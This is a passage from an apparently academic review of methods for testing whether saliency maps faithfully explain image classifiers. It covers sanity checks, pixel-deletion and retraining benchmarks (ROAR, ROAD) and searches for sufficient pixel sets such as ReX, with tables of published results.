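Even when the correct map is unknown, one can check whether the map changes when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two such tests. The parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. The data test trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compares the two networks' maps of the same image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation maps changed little when the upper layers' weights were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later attributed similar behaviour in other methods with modified backward rules to the loss of class information.

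Haddad and colleagues ran both tests on SLOC with VGG-16. Randomising even one layer reduced the rank correlation between the old and new maps to almost zero. For the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Its maps also had little in common with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

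A map that passes both tests depends on the model, but it may not cover everything the model uses. A method that found all the relevant regions and then deleted half of them from the map would still pass, because its output would change completely with the weights, but its coverage would be about one half. Failing is more informative, because a map that stays the same when the network has learned nothing cannot show what the network learned.

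The tests are also poor at ranking methods. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, showed that uninformative maps can score very well, since noise has little in common with any earlier map. They also found that a good map might change only partly, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Channels with large activations in those lower layers will probably still strongly influence the output, so the maps from before and after randomisation should be somewhat similar. Haddad and colleagues accept that the parameter test is inadequate for ranking methods and report it only for thoroughness.

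Hedström and colleagues tried to fix the parameter test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One version averages the maps over noisy copies of the image, so that noise in a method's maps no longer gives it an advantage. Another randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel. Both versions make dependence on the model easier to measure, but neither compares the map with the evidence that the trained network used.

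### Whether the results carry over to ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues object that a method may succeed on planted evidence because it happens to suit the shape of that evidence. They made two datasets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In one, a white number on a black rectangle gave the class, and in the other, white horizontal stripes encoded the class number in binary.

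They then wrote two simple rules for producing maps, Rect for the number dataset and Pooling for the stripe dataset. Rect finds the centre of gravity of an integrated gradients map and marks a square of 60 by 60 pixels there. Pooling divides the same map into seven horizontal bands and gives every pixel the average score of its band. By the measure of Zhou and colleagues, Rect placed 92% of its relevance in the planted regions of the number dataset, and Pooling placed 93% in those of the stripe dataset. Neither rule exceeded 60% on the other dataset.

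Both rules were built to exploit the test, so this does not show that the same effect explains the scores of established methods. However, a method could also benefit unintentionally. LIME's result in *AttributionLab* depended on the segmentation algorithm, and an algorithm that outlines uniformly coloured patches has an advantage when those patches are the correct answer.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues compared established saliency methods. They trained VGG-16 on the original photographs, on the photographs with planted numbers, and on the same numbers against a blank background, then ranked the methods by removing highlighted pixels and measuring the network's accuracy. Grad-CAM did better than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP on the original photographs, but much worse on both sets of images with numbers. The network's accuracy was 70.4% on the original photographs, 99.4%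 with planted numbers and 99.9% with the numbers alone. Planting the numbers had apparently replaced the task of recognizing photographs with the much easier one of reading numbers.

This is stronger evidence than the tailored rules provide, but it depends on a pixel-removal test, and Zhang and colleagues found that such tests can rank methods wrongly. The test may therefore account for part of the reversal. The order of the methods could also genuinely differ between networks, because a method that suits a network reading small numbers may not suit one that recognises animals.

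The objection applies less to FunnyBirds, where the network has to recognise several parts of an object from different viewpoints, but its cartoon birds are still much simpler than photographs. A failure in any of these experiments proves that a method is unreliable for at least one network. Grad-CAM's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that a method's performance on planted evidence does not reliably predict how well it will explain a classifier of ordinary photographs.

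## Tests that remove highlighted pixels from trained classifiers

A saliency map can also be tested on the classifier and photograph it explains. If the map marks everything the classifier used, removing the marked pixels should leave the classifier unable to recognise the image. The test needs no planted evidence or human annotations, and most papers that propose a new method now report one. *SVD-Fusion CAM* also reports one, but cautions that the altered images are unlike any the model was trained on.

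### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two standard tests along with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order of relevance, highest first, and records the class score at each step. Insertion starts from an image with little information and restores the pixels in the same order. In the original versions, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines formally, deletion sets pixels to zero and insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image. If s(k) is the class score after k of n equal steps, the area under the curve is

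area = (1/n) × Σₖ ½ [s(k − 1) + s(k)], for k from 1 to n.

A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

The two tests detect different gaps in coverage. Suppose an image consists of the two patches from the example functions and two irrelevant regions, all of equal size. One saliency map ranks both patches above the irrelevant regions. Another misses the second patch and ranks it last.

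| Function | Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-patch | Both patches first | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Either-patch | Second patch last | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both-patches | Both patches first | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Both-patches | Second patch last | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For the either-patch function, insertion cannot detect the missing patch because the first patch already restores the full score. Deletion detects it because the score stays at 1 until the second patch is removed. For the both-patches function, only insertion detects the missing patch. A paper that reports only the insertion area or only the deletion area can therefore miss one of these types of omission.

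The areas also depend on the model. The map with full coverage of the either-patch function has a deletion area of 0.375, while the incomplete map of the both-patches function has a deletion area of 0.125. An area is meaningful only when compared with the areas of other maps of the same predictions, and it can't be converted into a percentage of the evidence covered.

Both tests use only the rank order of the pixels' scores. Li and colleagues give the example of two maps that score the same three features (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both maps produce the same curves, although the second attributes almost everything to one feature. This matters for coverage because a map could give the second patch a score of 0.001 and the irrelevant regions 0. Its curves would be perfect, but a person looking at the heat map would not see the second patch highlighted.

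### Unfamiliar images and ROAR

A class score may also fall because the altered image is unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

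Choosing a different fill value does not remove the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the fills that remove information most effectively also make images diverge from the training data faster, and that inpainting doesn't resolve this trade-off. Insertion has a further bias because its starting image is already unlike the training data. Maps score well if their top pixels quickly make the image resemble the training data, but these may not be the pixels that mattered in the original photograph.

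Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for remove and retrain. It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the map's favour.

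Hooker and colleagues showed why the third step, retraining, helps by using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put all the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone.

On three datasets of real photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad was also worse than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, with no other change, made them slightly better than random, so they may have failed partly because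 they ranked pixels with negative scores as the least important.

Other researchers obtained similar results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels highlighted by integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that integrated gradients satisfies the completeness axiom but still does badly in ROAR, which is further evidence that a correct total does not guarantee coverage.

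ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it does not quite measure coverage. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by their faces, although snow in the background would also identify them. A correct map marks the face and leaves the snow blank. Once the face is removed, a new network can learn to use the snow, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. A sharp fall is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. If accuracy stays high, the map may have missed something the classifier used, or the images may contain evidence that the classifier ignored.

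### Networks that learn from the holes

Retraining creates another problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 by removing 70% of the pixels from every training and test image in two ways. The first method removed a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The second removed the centre and a small area near the edge, and the position of that small area depended on the class.

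| Network | Centre removed | Centre and class-dependent edge area removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 29% |
| Retrained on the altered images | 60% | 88% |

(The chart shows 0.60 for the retrained network in the first column, while its caption gives 0.66. The difference between the two retrained networks is more than 20 percentage points with either figure.)

Both alterations destroyed the informative centre, so the higher accuracy in the second case came from the position of the hole. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed only 5% of each training image, again at a position near the edge that depended on the class. The objects were almost intact, but the retrained network had learned to rely on the hole instead of the object, and it classified only 32% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 89% for the original network.

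Li and colleagues designed these holes to reveal the class, so the experiments don't show how often real saliency maps do so. They could, because each map is computed for a particular class and its outline may differ systematically between classes. This leakage raises accuracy and makes a map look worse than it is. In tests without retraining, unfamiliar images lower the class score and make a map look better than it is.

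*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (remove and debias), which is designed to avoid both problems. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to recognise than a constant colour does. With this fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking of the methods. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore skips retraining and needs far less computation than ROAR.

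### The advantage of blurry maps

Both tests favour smooth maps, regardless of what the maps reveal about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates this by running ROAR on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, with two pixel-removal methods that do not depend on the classifier.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing random single pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
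|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels in a picture of a bird, but not a solid rectangle that hides the bird. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy after retraining as a sign of a better explanation, so it would score a random rectangle highly even though the rectangle's position doesn't depend on the model.

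Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps. They used a standard result from information theory to prove that blurring cannot add information about the model, since it uses only the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse and whose ROAR results were inconclusive. Among unblurred maps, a simple measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

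This weakens the evidence for Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation on CIFAR-10, since both produce smooth maps. The 2021 paper that reported those results also raised this possibility. The paper's own method did slightly worse at first but matched the other two when its maps were smoothed.

Blurring a saliency map may still improve its coverage in a limited sense. If a classifier can recognise a wheel from half of its pixels, and the map marks every second pixel, the classifier can still recognise the wheel after the marked pixels are removed. Blurring extends the map to the pixels in between, but it would do the same for a classifier that needed only the pixels originally marked.

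### Li and colleagues' measures of coverage and soundness

Li and colleagues wanted a test that keeps the trained classifier fixed and accounts for the size of the scores. Since nobody knows how much information each pixel holds for the model, they compare the coverage and soundness of methods indirectly. They assume that if the model performs worse on one set of pixels than on another, the first set contains less of the information the model uses.

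The coverage test follows from this. It scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and removes every pixel with a score above a threshold t, using ROAD's fill. It then records

loss(t) = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the altered images

for thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.1. If one method causes a larger loss than another, less information remains in its altered images, so its maps have higher coverage. The loss ranks methods but does not say what share of the information any of them covers.

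Deletion removes the same number of pixels for every map, whereas this test removes every pixel whose score exceeds the threshold. If each map's scores are divided by their maximum, a threshold of 0.5 removes two pixels for a map with scores (1, 2, 3) but only one for a map with scores (1, 1.1, 100).

The soundness test adds pixels instead of removing them, starting from an empty image. It inserts the highest-ranked 2% of pixels first and then 1% at a time. If a step raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, the test counts the relevance of the new pixels as false. Soundness is the share of relevance not counted as false. Li and colleagues compare methods at equal levels of accuracy.

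The example functions show some weaknesses in these tests. For the either-patch function, a map that marks one patch has coverage ½ but causes no loss, just like a blank map. In the soundness test, the second patch adds nothing once the first is visible, so its relevance would count as false if the test continued that far. The proof behind the soundness test treats equal accuracy as equal information, which is wrong whenever evidence is redundant. This inference also doesn't follow from the stated assumption, which covers only unequal accuracy. For the both-patches function, the first patch adds nothing on its own, so its relevance would count as false even though the model needs it. Li and colleagues recognise that a feature's contribution depends on which others are visible, and add pixels in batches to reduce the resulting bias.

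The tests assume that a model does better when more of the evidence it uses is visible. This assumption fails for evidence against a class, because the model can do worse when a region that lowers the class score is visible. The tests set negative saliency scores to zero, so they cannot measure whether a map covers such evidence.

Using thresholds also makes the coverage test sensitive to a map's overall brightness. Li and colleagues added a constant to the scores in some maps and subtracted it in others, which had little effect on the order of the pixels. Their measures clearly separated the altered maps from the originals, while deletion and ROAD hardly did. They consider this an advantage, and it is one if the scores are meant literally, but it also means that brightening a map increases its measured coverage. The soundness test is supposed to detect this, so the two results should be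 read together.

### The comparison on VGG-16

Li and colleagues applied both tests to a VGG-16 classifier and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class. They compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP, extremal perturbation and two methods based on an information bottleneck, IBA and InputIBA. IBA masks a hidden layer to let through as little information about the image as possible while keeping what is needed to predict the class. InputIBA extends this to the pixels to get finer maps.

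Extremal perturbation had the highest coverage, while Grad-CAM and IBA did well on soundness. No method was best at both. Li and colleagues recommend extremal perturbation for uses such as clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature is harmful, and Grad-CAM or IBA where false highlights would do more harm.

The coverage result only partly supports model-free methods. Extremal perturbation is a mixed method, the other five are model-specific, and the comparison included no purely model-free method such as RISE or LIME. The threshold may also have helped extremal perturbation, which searches for a region that preserves the class score. Many pixels in such a region are likely to have high saliency scores, whereas integrated gradients tends to produce a few bright pixels among many faint ones.

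Li and colleagues also tested whether averaging over noisy copies of an image improves integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all raised its soundness considerably, but only SmoothGrad raised its coverage, and only slightly. Averaging seems to remove false highlights more than it uncovers missing evidence. None of the three showed a clear benefit on the ROAD and deletion tests, which supports measuring coverage and soundness separately.

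### SLOC and other methods on four networks

Haddad and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of the two families in 2025, testing SLOC against 14 other methods. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201) and two vision transformers (ViT-Small and ViT-Base). They removed or inserted 5% of the pixels at a time, using black for missing pixels. Each cell in the table gives the deletion area (lower is better), then the insertion area (higher is better), both in percent.

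| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC (model-free) | 8.3 / 58.3 | 9.1 / 60.5 | 12.5 / 66.5 | 15.7 / 59.9 |
| RISE (model-free) | 12.0 / 51.9 | 14.3 / 53.0 | 23.5 / 57.9 | 32.7 / 50.1 |
| Extremal perturbation (mixed) | 11.5 / 54.5 | 12.9 / 55.0 | 21.7 / 60.8 | 25.2 / 59.0 |
| Grad-CAM (model-specific) | 12.6 / 56.7 | 13.0 / 58.0 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients (model-specific) | 7.8 / 37.1 | 11.2 / 44.1 | – | – |
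| Transformer Attribution (model-specific) | – | – | 14.9 / 56.4 | 21.5 / 51.6 |

SLOC, extremal perturbation and RISE rank in that order on all four networks in both tests, but their position relative to the model-specific methods changes on the transformers. RISE and extremal perturbation have better deletion scores than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but clearly worse ones than Transformer Attribution on both transformers. RISE drops furthest, and on ViT-Base it has the worst result of all the methods in both tests. Haddad and colleagues did not run Grad-CAM or integrated gradients on the transformers, so we can't tell from the table whether the ranking of those two methods would change too.

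Neither family has a consistent advantage. SLOC does best overall and needs only the model's outputs, but RISE also needs only the outputs and does less well. SLOC's lead in insertion is small on the convolutional networks, at less than two points over Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but larger on photographs with several objects. On 1,000 images from the Pascal VOC dataset, SLOC's insertion area for DenseNet-201 was 39.0%, compared with 34.9% for Grad-CAM.

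SLOC has an advantage in these tests because it fits its scores to the model's outputs for partly blacked-out images, and the tests measure the model's outputs for other such images. RISE has the same advantage, so this cannot fully explain SLOC's better scores. One variant of SLOC chooses the map with the best difference between insertion and deletion for each image. Its scores are even better, but they aren't independent evidence, and the table omits them.

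Haddad and colleagues report six other measures, and SLOC scores best on most of them. Some of the six overlap with the two in the table. For example, one removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. With the same black fill, this produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

Deletion and insertion can favour different versions of the same method. When Haddad and colleagues ran SLOC's optimisation for longer on ViT-Small, its deletion area improved from 14.0% after 75 steps to 12.1% after 1,000. Its insertion area was best after 75 steps, at 68.9%, and then declined to 66.2%. They explain that maps concentrated on a small, compact region get low deletion scores. Such concentration is a doubtful goal for anyone interested in coverage. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) similarly criticises both tests for favouring maps focused on the few most sensitive pixels over maps that give each part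 of a bird a single value.

A single score can be misleading. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients beats SLOC in deletion but comes last of all the methods in insertion. Its highest-ranked pixels are scattered, and Hooker and colleagues found that blacking out scattered pixels disrupts a network that hasn't been retrained, even when the pixels are random. Its good deletion score may therefore be due more to the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images than to the map's coverage.

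### Methods that search for the best order

A comparison by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *PhaseWin* supports that reading. They divided each image into 50 superpixels and converted every map into a ranking of these regions, so no method could gain from removing scattered pixels. They tested 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, including ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-L/14 from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The cells again give deletion and insertion areas in percent.

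| Method | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 36.4 / 46.5 | 47.8 / 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 33.5 / 50.6 | 50.1 / 42.1 |
| RISE | 24.3 / 60.8 | 31.6 / 63.6 |
| Greedy search | 14.5 / 79.3 | 13.9 / 82.4 |
| PhaseWin | 15.6 / 76.7 | 16.3 / 79.9 |

With regions larger than a single pixel, integrated gradients does much worse than RISE in both deletion and insertion, on both the transformer and the convolutional network. It had the better deletion score on ResNet-50, where the test removed single pixels. The networks differ between the tests, so region size may not be the only cause of the change.

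The two search methods in the table are model-free. They give each set of regions S the value

class score with only S visible + 1 − class score with S hidden.

Greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises this value most. PhaseWin re-examines only the promising candidates at each stage, which cut the number of model runs per image on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 1,736 to 872.

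This value works well for the example functions because the search ranks both patches first, whether they are redundant or both necessary. The first patch raises the value from 0 to 1, the second raises it from 1 to 2, and irrelevant regions add nothing. However, the ranking cannot be used to tell which function produced it.

The search methods' large lead is less impressive than it looks because they maximise nearly the same value that the tests measure. Insertion rewards a high class score when only the top regions are visible, and deletion rewards a low one when they are hidden. A thorough search could also find combinations of regions that produce extreme outputs in altered images but did not matter in the original.

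Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which hides random sets of regions and correlates the drop in the class score with the total relevance of the hidden regions. On CLIP ViT-L/14, integrated gradients had the highest μ-fidelity of the eight methods tested (0.189), followed by greedy search (0.174), PhaseWin (0.172) and RISE (0.151). On CLIP's ResNet-101, greedy search scored slightly higher than integrated gradients (0.210 and 0.205). The correlations are all low, and the large differences between the methods in deletion and insertion almost disappear when the test hides regions at random instead of in each map's order of relevance.

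## Searches for sufficient and necessary pixels

Greedy search and PhaseWin rank every region of an image. Other searches stop earlier and return either a sufficient set of pixels, which is enough on its own to preserve the predicted class, or a necessary set, which changes that class when masked. A single run of the classifier can confirm either effect, but not a relevance score. A set that passes this check can still omit much of the evidence the classifier used.

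### The sets of the two example functions

In the either-patch function, each patch alone is a sufficient set, and only the two together form a necessary set. In the both-patches function, it is the other way round. The complete pixel set consists of both patches in each case, but the lists of sufficient sets differ, so a reader with the whole list can tell the functions apart.

The list of sufficient sets also determines the necessary sets if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never makes it lose the class. Hiding pixels then preserves the class if and only if at least one sufficient set stays fully visible, so a necessary set must contain at least one pixel from every sufficient set. A necessary set needs both patches in the either-patch function, but only one in the both-patches function.

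A single sufficient set from the list gives much less information. If we know only that the first patch is sufficient, we cannot tell whether the second is also sufficient or has no effect.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for several sufficient sets in the same input. The user chooses a threshold τ, and each set has to keep the class score at or above τ when average values replace all other pixels. The search is model-free and has three steps:

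1. Start with the whole image and mask the pixel whose removal lowers the class score least. Repeat until no pixel is left.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the class score reaches τ. The restored pixels form the first set.
3. Mask that set in the original image and repeat both steps on the remaining pixels. Stop when these no longer reach τ.

The search works backwards because some evidence counts only in combination. With the both-patches function, adding either patch alone to a blank image would not raise the output, so a forward search would miss its importance. The backward search returns both patches as one set for that function, and each patch as a separate set for the either-patch function. Carter and colleagues prove more general versions of both results, for functions that resemble logical AND and OR.

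They also require that masking all the sets together brings the class score below τ, and they describe this as a form of completeness, but it is weaker than coverage. The sets cannot share pixels, so a region that works only together with pixels from an earlier set can be left out. The sets can also omit evidence against the class. For example, if the class score rises with a weighted sum of the inputs, no set contains a pixel that counts against the class. If the fully masked image already reaches τ, the search returns nothing.

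For an image with p pixels, finding the first set takes about p²/2 runs, or 1.3 billion for a 224 by 224 image. Carter and colleagues therefore tested the search on handwritten digits, comparing a convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one. The two performed similarly, but the sets that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. For the digit 4, the convolutional network mostly relied on short connected strokes, while the fully connected one used pixels from all over the digit.

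### When 5% of the pixels is enough

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to photographs. Its faster version uses the network's gradients to choose many pixels to mask at each step, so it is a mixed method. On CIFAR-10, pixel sets averaging less than 5% of the image kept the confidence at 99% or more. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average for a confidence of 90%.

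Many of these sets made no sense to people. For a pizza, the pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. Four participants correctly named the class of CIFAR-10 images 19.2% of the time when only 5% of the pixels were left, compared with about 94% for people who see whole images. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence where a person sees none. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would also make no sense to people.

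To check whether the evidence was real, they trained new networks on only the 5% sets. A ResNet18 reached an accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 95.2% with full images and 51.3% with random pixels. They conclude that the sets contain genuine patterns of the dataset. This conclusion is uncertain because the positions of the kept pixels could also indicate the class. A trained network had chosen those pixels to support its own prediction, which was usually correct. Li and colleagues demonstrated the same leakage with holes near the edge of an image.

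The original networks were more confident with 5% of the pixels than with the whole image, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. The other 95% therefore lowered confidence on balance, and a user who saw only the sufficient set would not learn this. The two search algorithms also found different, equally valid sets. With one network, the pixels clustered along the bottom border only because of how the search broke ties. When evidence is redundant, details of the search can determine which part of it a user sees.

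### Looking for more than one set

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searches for several sufficient sets from the start. It divides the image into coarse patches, since testing combinations of single pixels would take too long, and uses an existing heat map to pick the most relevant patches. A beam search then extends a fixed number of promising combinations in parallel until it finds minimal sets that keep the class score above a threshold. The sets must be distinct but can overlap. A structured attention graph shows how different combinations of patches affect the classifier's confidence.

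This can show a user that a classifier has alternatives, which a single heat map cannot. However, the search considers only patches in the initial selection, so if the heat map gives a low score to a patch that would have been sufficient alone, no set will contain it.

In *Cascading Class Activation Mapping*, Choi, Kim and Choi (2026) present CasCAM, a method that masks the strongest evidence in a class activation map, computes a new map to see what else the network would use, and repeats. It works with nine existing methods, and Choi and colleagues report that it uncovers the full range of evidence.

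The example functions suggest a limit to that claim. If the first map marks only one patch of the either-patch function, masking that patch lets the next map find the other. In the both-patches function, masking one patch brings the score to zero, so the next map cannot find the second patch. The procedure also finds evidence that the network uses only when other evidence is missing. For example, a husky classifier might use the dog's body only when the face is masked. Whether a complete map should include the body depends on the definition of completeness, and under Amoukou and Brunel's principle it should not.

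### ReX and its responsibility ranking

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a model-free tool that ranks pixels and then extracts a sufficient set. The paper defines a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. Each patch therefore has a responsibility of 1 in the either-patch function and ½ in the both-patches function.

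Calculating this exactly would mean testing every subset of pixels, so ReX approximates it:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on combinations of visible rectangles.
2. Score each rectangle's responsibility.
3. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again, while keeping visible any other rectangle that the class depends on. Stop when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
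4. Repeat the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and average the scores.
5. Reveal the pixels on a masked image, highest responsibility first, until the original class returns.

The score in step 2 differs slightly from the definition: it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles one has to hide before hiding this one changes the class. This swaps the values for the example functions, so each patch gets ½ in the either-patch function and 1 in the both-patches function. The two patches in each function still get equal scores, so the maps look the same after rescaling.

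By default, ReX refines only the smallest combination of parts that keeps the class. Each starting cut therefore finds one set of evidence, and the map includes other evidence only if another cut finds it. In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, the map first showed peaks on both sides of the person. After 100 starting cuts, the rear tyre dominated the map and the other peak had shrunk, although a second sufficient set still existed.

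In a photograph of a starfish, the map had four peaks, and each gave a separate sufficient set of pixels. Chockler and colleagues use this image to criticise the deletion test, because the class score stays high until all four sets are deleted. They are right that a high deletion area need not mean a bad map, but they go too far in dismissing the test as a measure of quality, since a map of the same starfish that missed three of the four sets would normally have an even higher deletion area.

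They prefer to measure how much of the image a ranking has to reveal before the class returns. These are their averages for ImageNet photographs:

| Ranking | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

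ReX needs the fewest pixels on all three networks. Grad-CAM comes second on the two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and ConvNeXt) but last on the transformer, so access to the network gives no consistent advantage. The Kernel SHAP results are probably weak evidence about Shapley values, because its insertion and deletion areas were almost equal on every network, as they would be for a random ranking. Chockler and colleagues ran all the tools with default settings, which may not have suited Kernel SHAP.

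A small sufficient set shows that a ranking puts enough evidence for the class first, but the ranking may still miss other evidence. Suppose regions A and B together are enough for the class, and so are C and D. All four have a responsibility of ½. A ranking that starts with A, C and B has to reveal three regions, though C is unnecessary. A ranking that starts with A and B needs only two, so it scores better on this test even if it gives C and D no relevance and so leaves out half of the evidence.

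### More pixels can change the class

Kelly and Chockler show by example that adding pixels from the same image to a sufficient set can change the classification. A ResNet50 classifies a photograph as "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and does the same when given only a small set of the photograph's pixels on a masked background. When a few more of the photograph's pixels are added, the label changes to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

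The classifier is therefore not monotonic, which makes it much harder to confirm that a sufficient set is minimal. With a monotonic classifier, one could check a sufficient set of n pixels in n runs, masking a different pixel each time, because if any smaller subset kept the class, so would some subset missing only one pixel. Without monotonicity, removing any single pixel might change the class even though some much smaller subset keeps it, so a full check could require testing almost all of the 2ⁿ subsets.

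Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a given set is a sufficient, necessary or complete pixel set is co-NP-complete. A counterexample, such as a smaller set that also works, is quick to verify. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can always confirm quickly that no counterexample exists. Practical searches for large images therefore use approximations.

For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If they shared none, hiding the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set visible, and the classifier would still predict the class. For other classifiers, the two sets may have no pixels in common, so a user who sees only a sufficient set may see none of a region whose removal changes the prediction.

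A stricter definition avoids this by requiring the classifier to output the same class whichever other pixels of the image are visible. A set that meets this requirement shares at least one pixel with every necessary set, even if the classifier is not monotonic. The small ladybug set fails the requirement, as the newt example shows. The number of combinations of visible pixels doubles with each pixel outside the set, so nobody can test them all for an ordinary photograph.

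### Sets that match the original confidence

A sufficient set only has to restore the original class, which can be a weak requirement when there are 1,000 classes. For a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, Kelly and Chockler's sufficient set gives "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04. They therefore let the user require the set to reach a fraction δ of the original confidence. Their strictest version, the 1-complete set, is sufficient and necessary and also reproduces the original confidence.

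Their greedy algorithm starts from a ranking of the pixels and keeps two images, one fully masked and one intact. At each step, it reveals the next pixel in the first image and masks it in the second. It has found a complete set when the classifier assigns the class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. It then adds adjustment pixels to match the original confidence, taking the highest-ranked remaining pixels if the confidence is too low and the lowest-ranked if it is too high. By default, it stops when the two confidences agree to four decimal places.

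The algorithm never goes back to remove superfluous pixels, so its sets may be larger than necessary. It also tests only two images per step, which is not enough to establish that the classifier would assign the same class on other backgrounds.

For the washbasin, the complete set had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph's. Although the network classified the adjustment pixels alone as a washbasin, they lowered the confidence to 0.6, and the resulting set covered 82% of the image.

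Hiding a complete set does not remove all the evidence the network uses. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the set, which lay around the muzzle, changed the network's label to "guenon", another monkey. The set distinguished the colobus from the guenon, but evidence that the animal was a monkey remained outside it.

Even a 1-complete set can leave out evidence. Suppose the class score is the sum of 0.6 from region A, 0.2 from region B and −0.2 from region C, and the classifier assigns the class when the score exceeds 0.5. Region A alone gives 0.6, the same as the whole image, and hiding it reduces the score to 0, so the classifier no longer assigns the class. Region A is therefore a 1-complete set, although it omits B and C, which both affect the score but cancel each other.

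Kelly and Chockler compared rankings by applying the same extraction to ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM. They used three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and the transformer Swin-T) and three collections of photographs.

| Ranking | Average sufficient set | Average set with the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (4% of the image) | 53% of the image |
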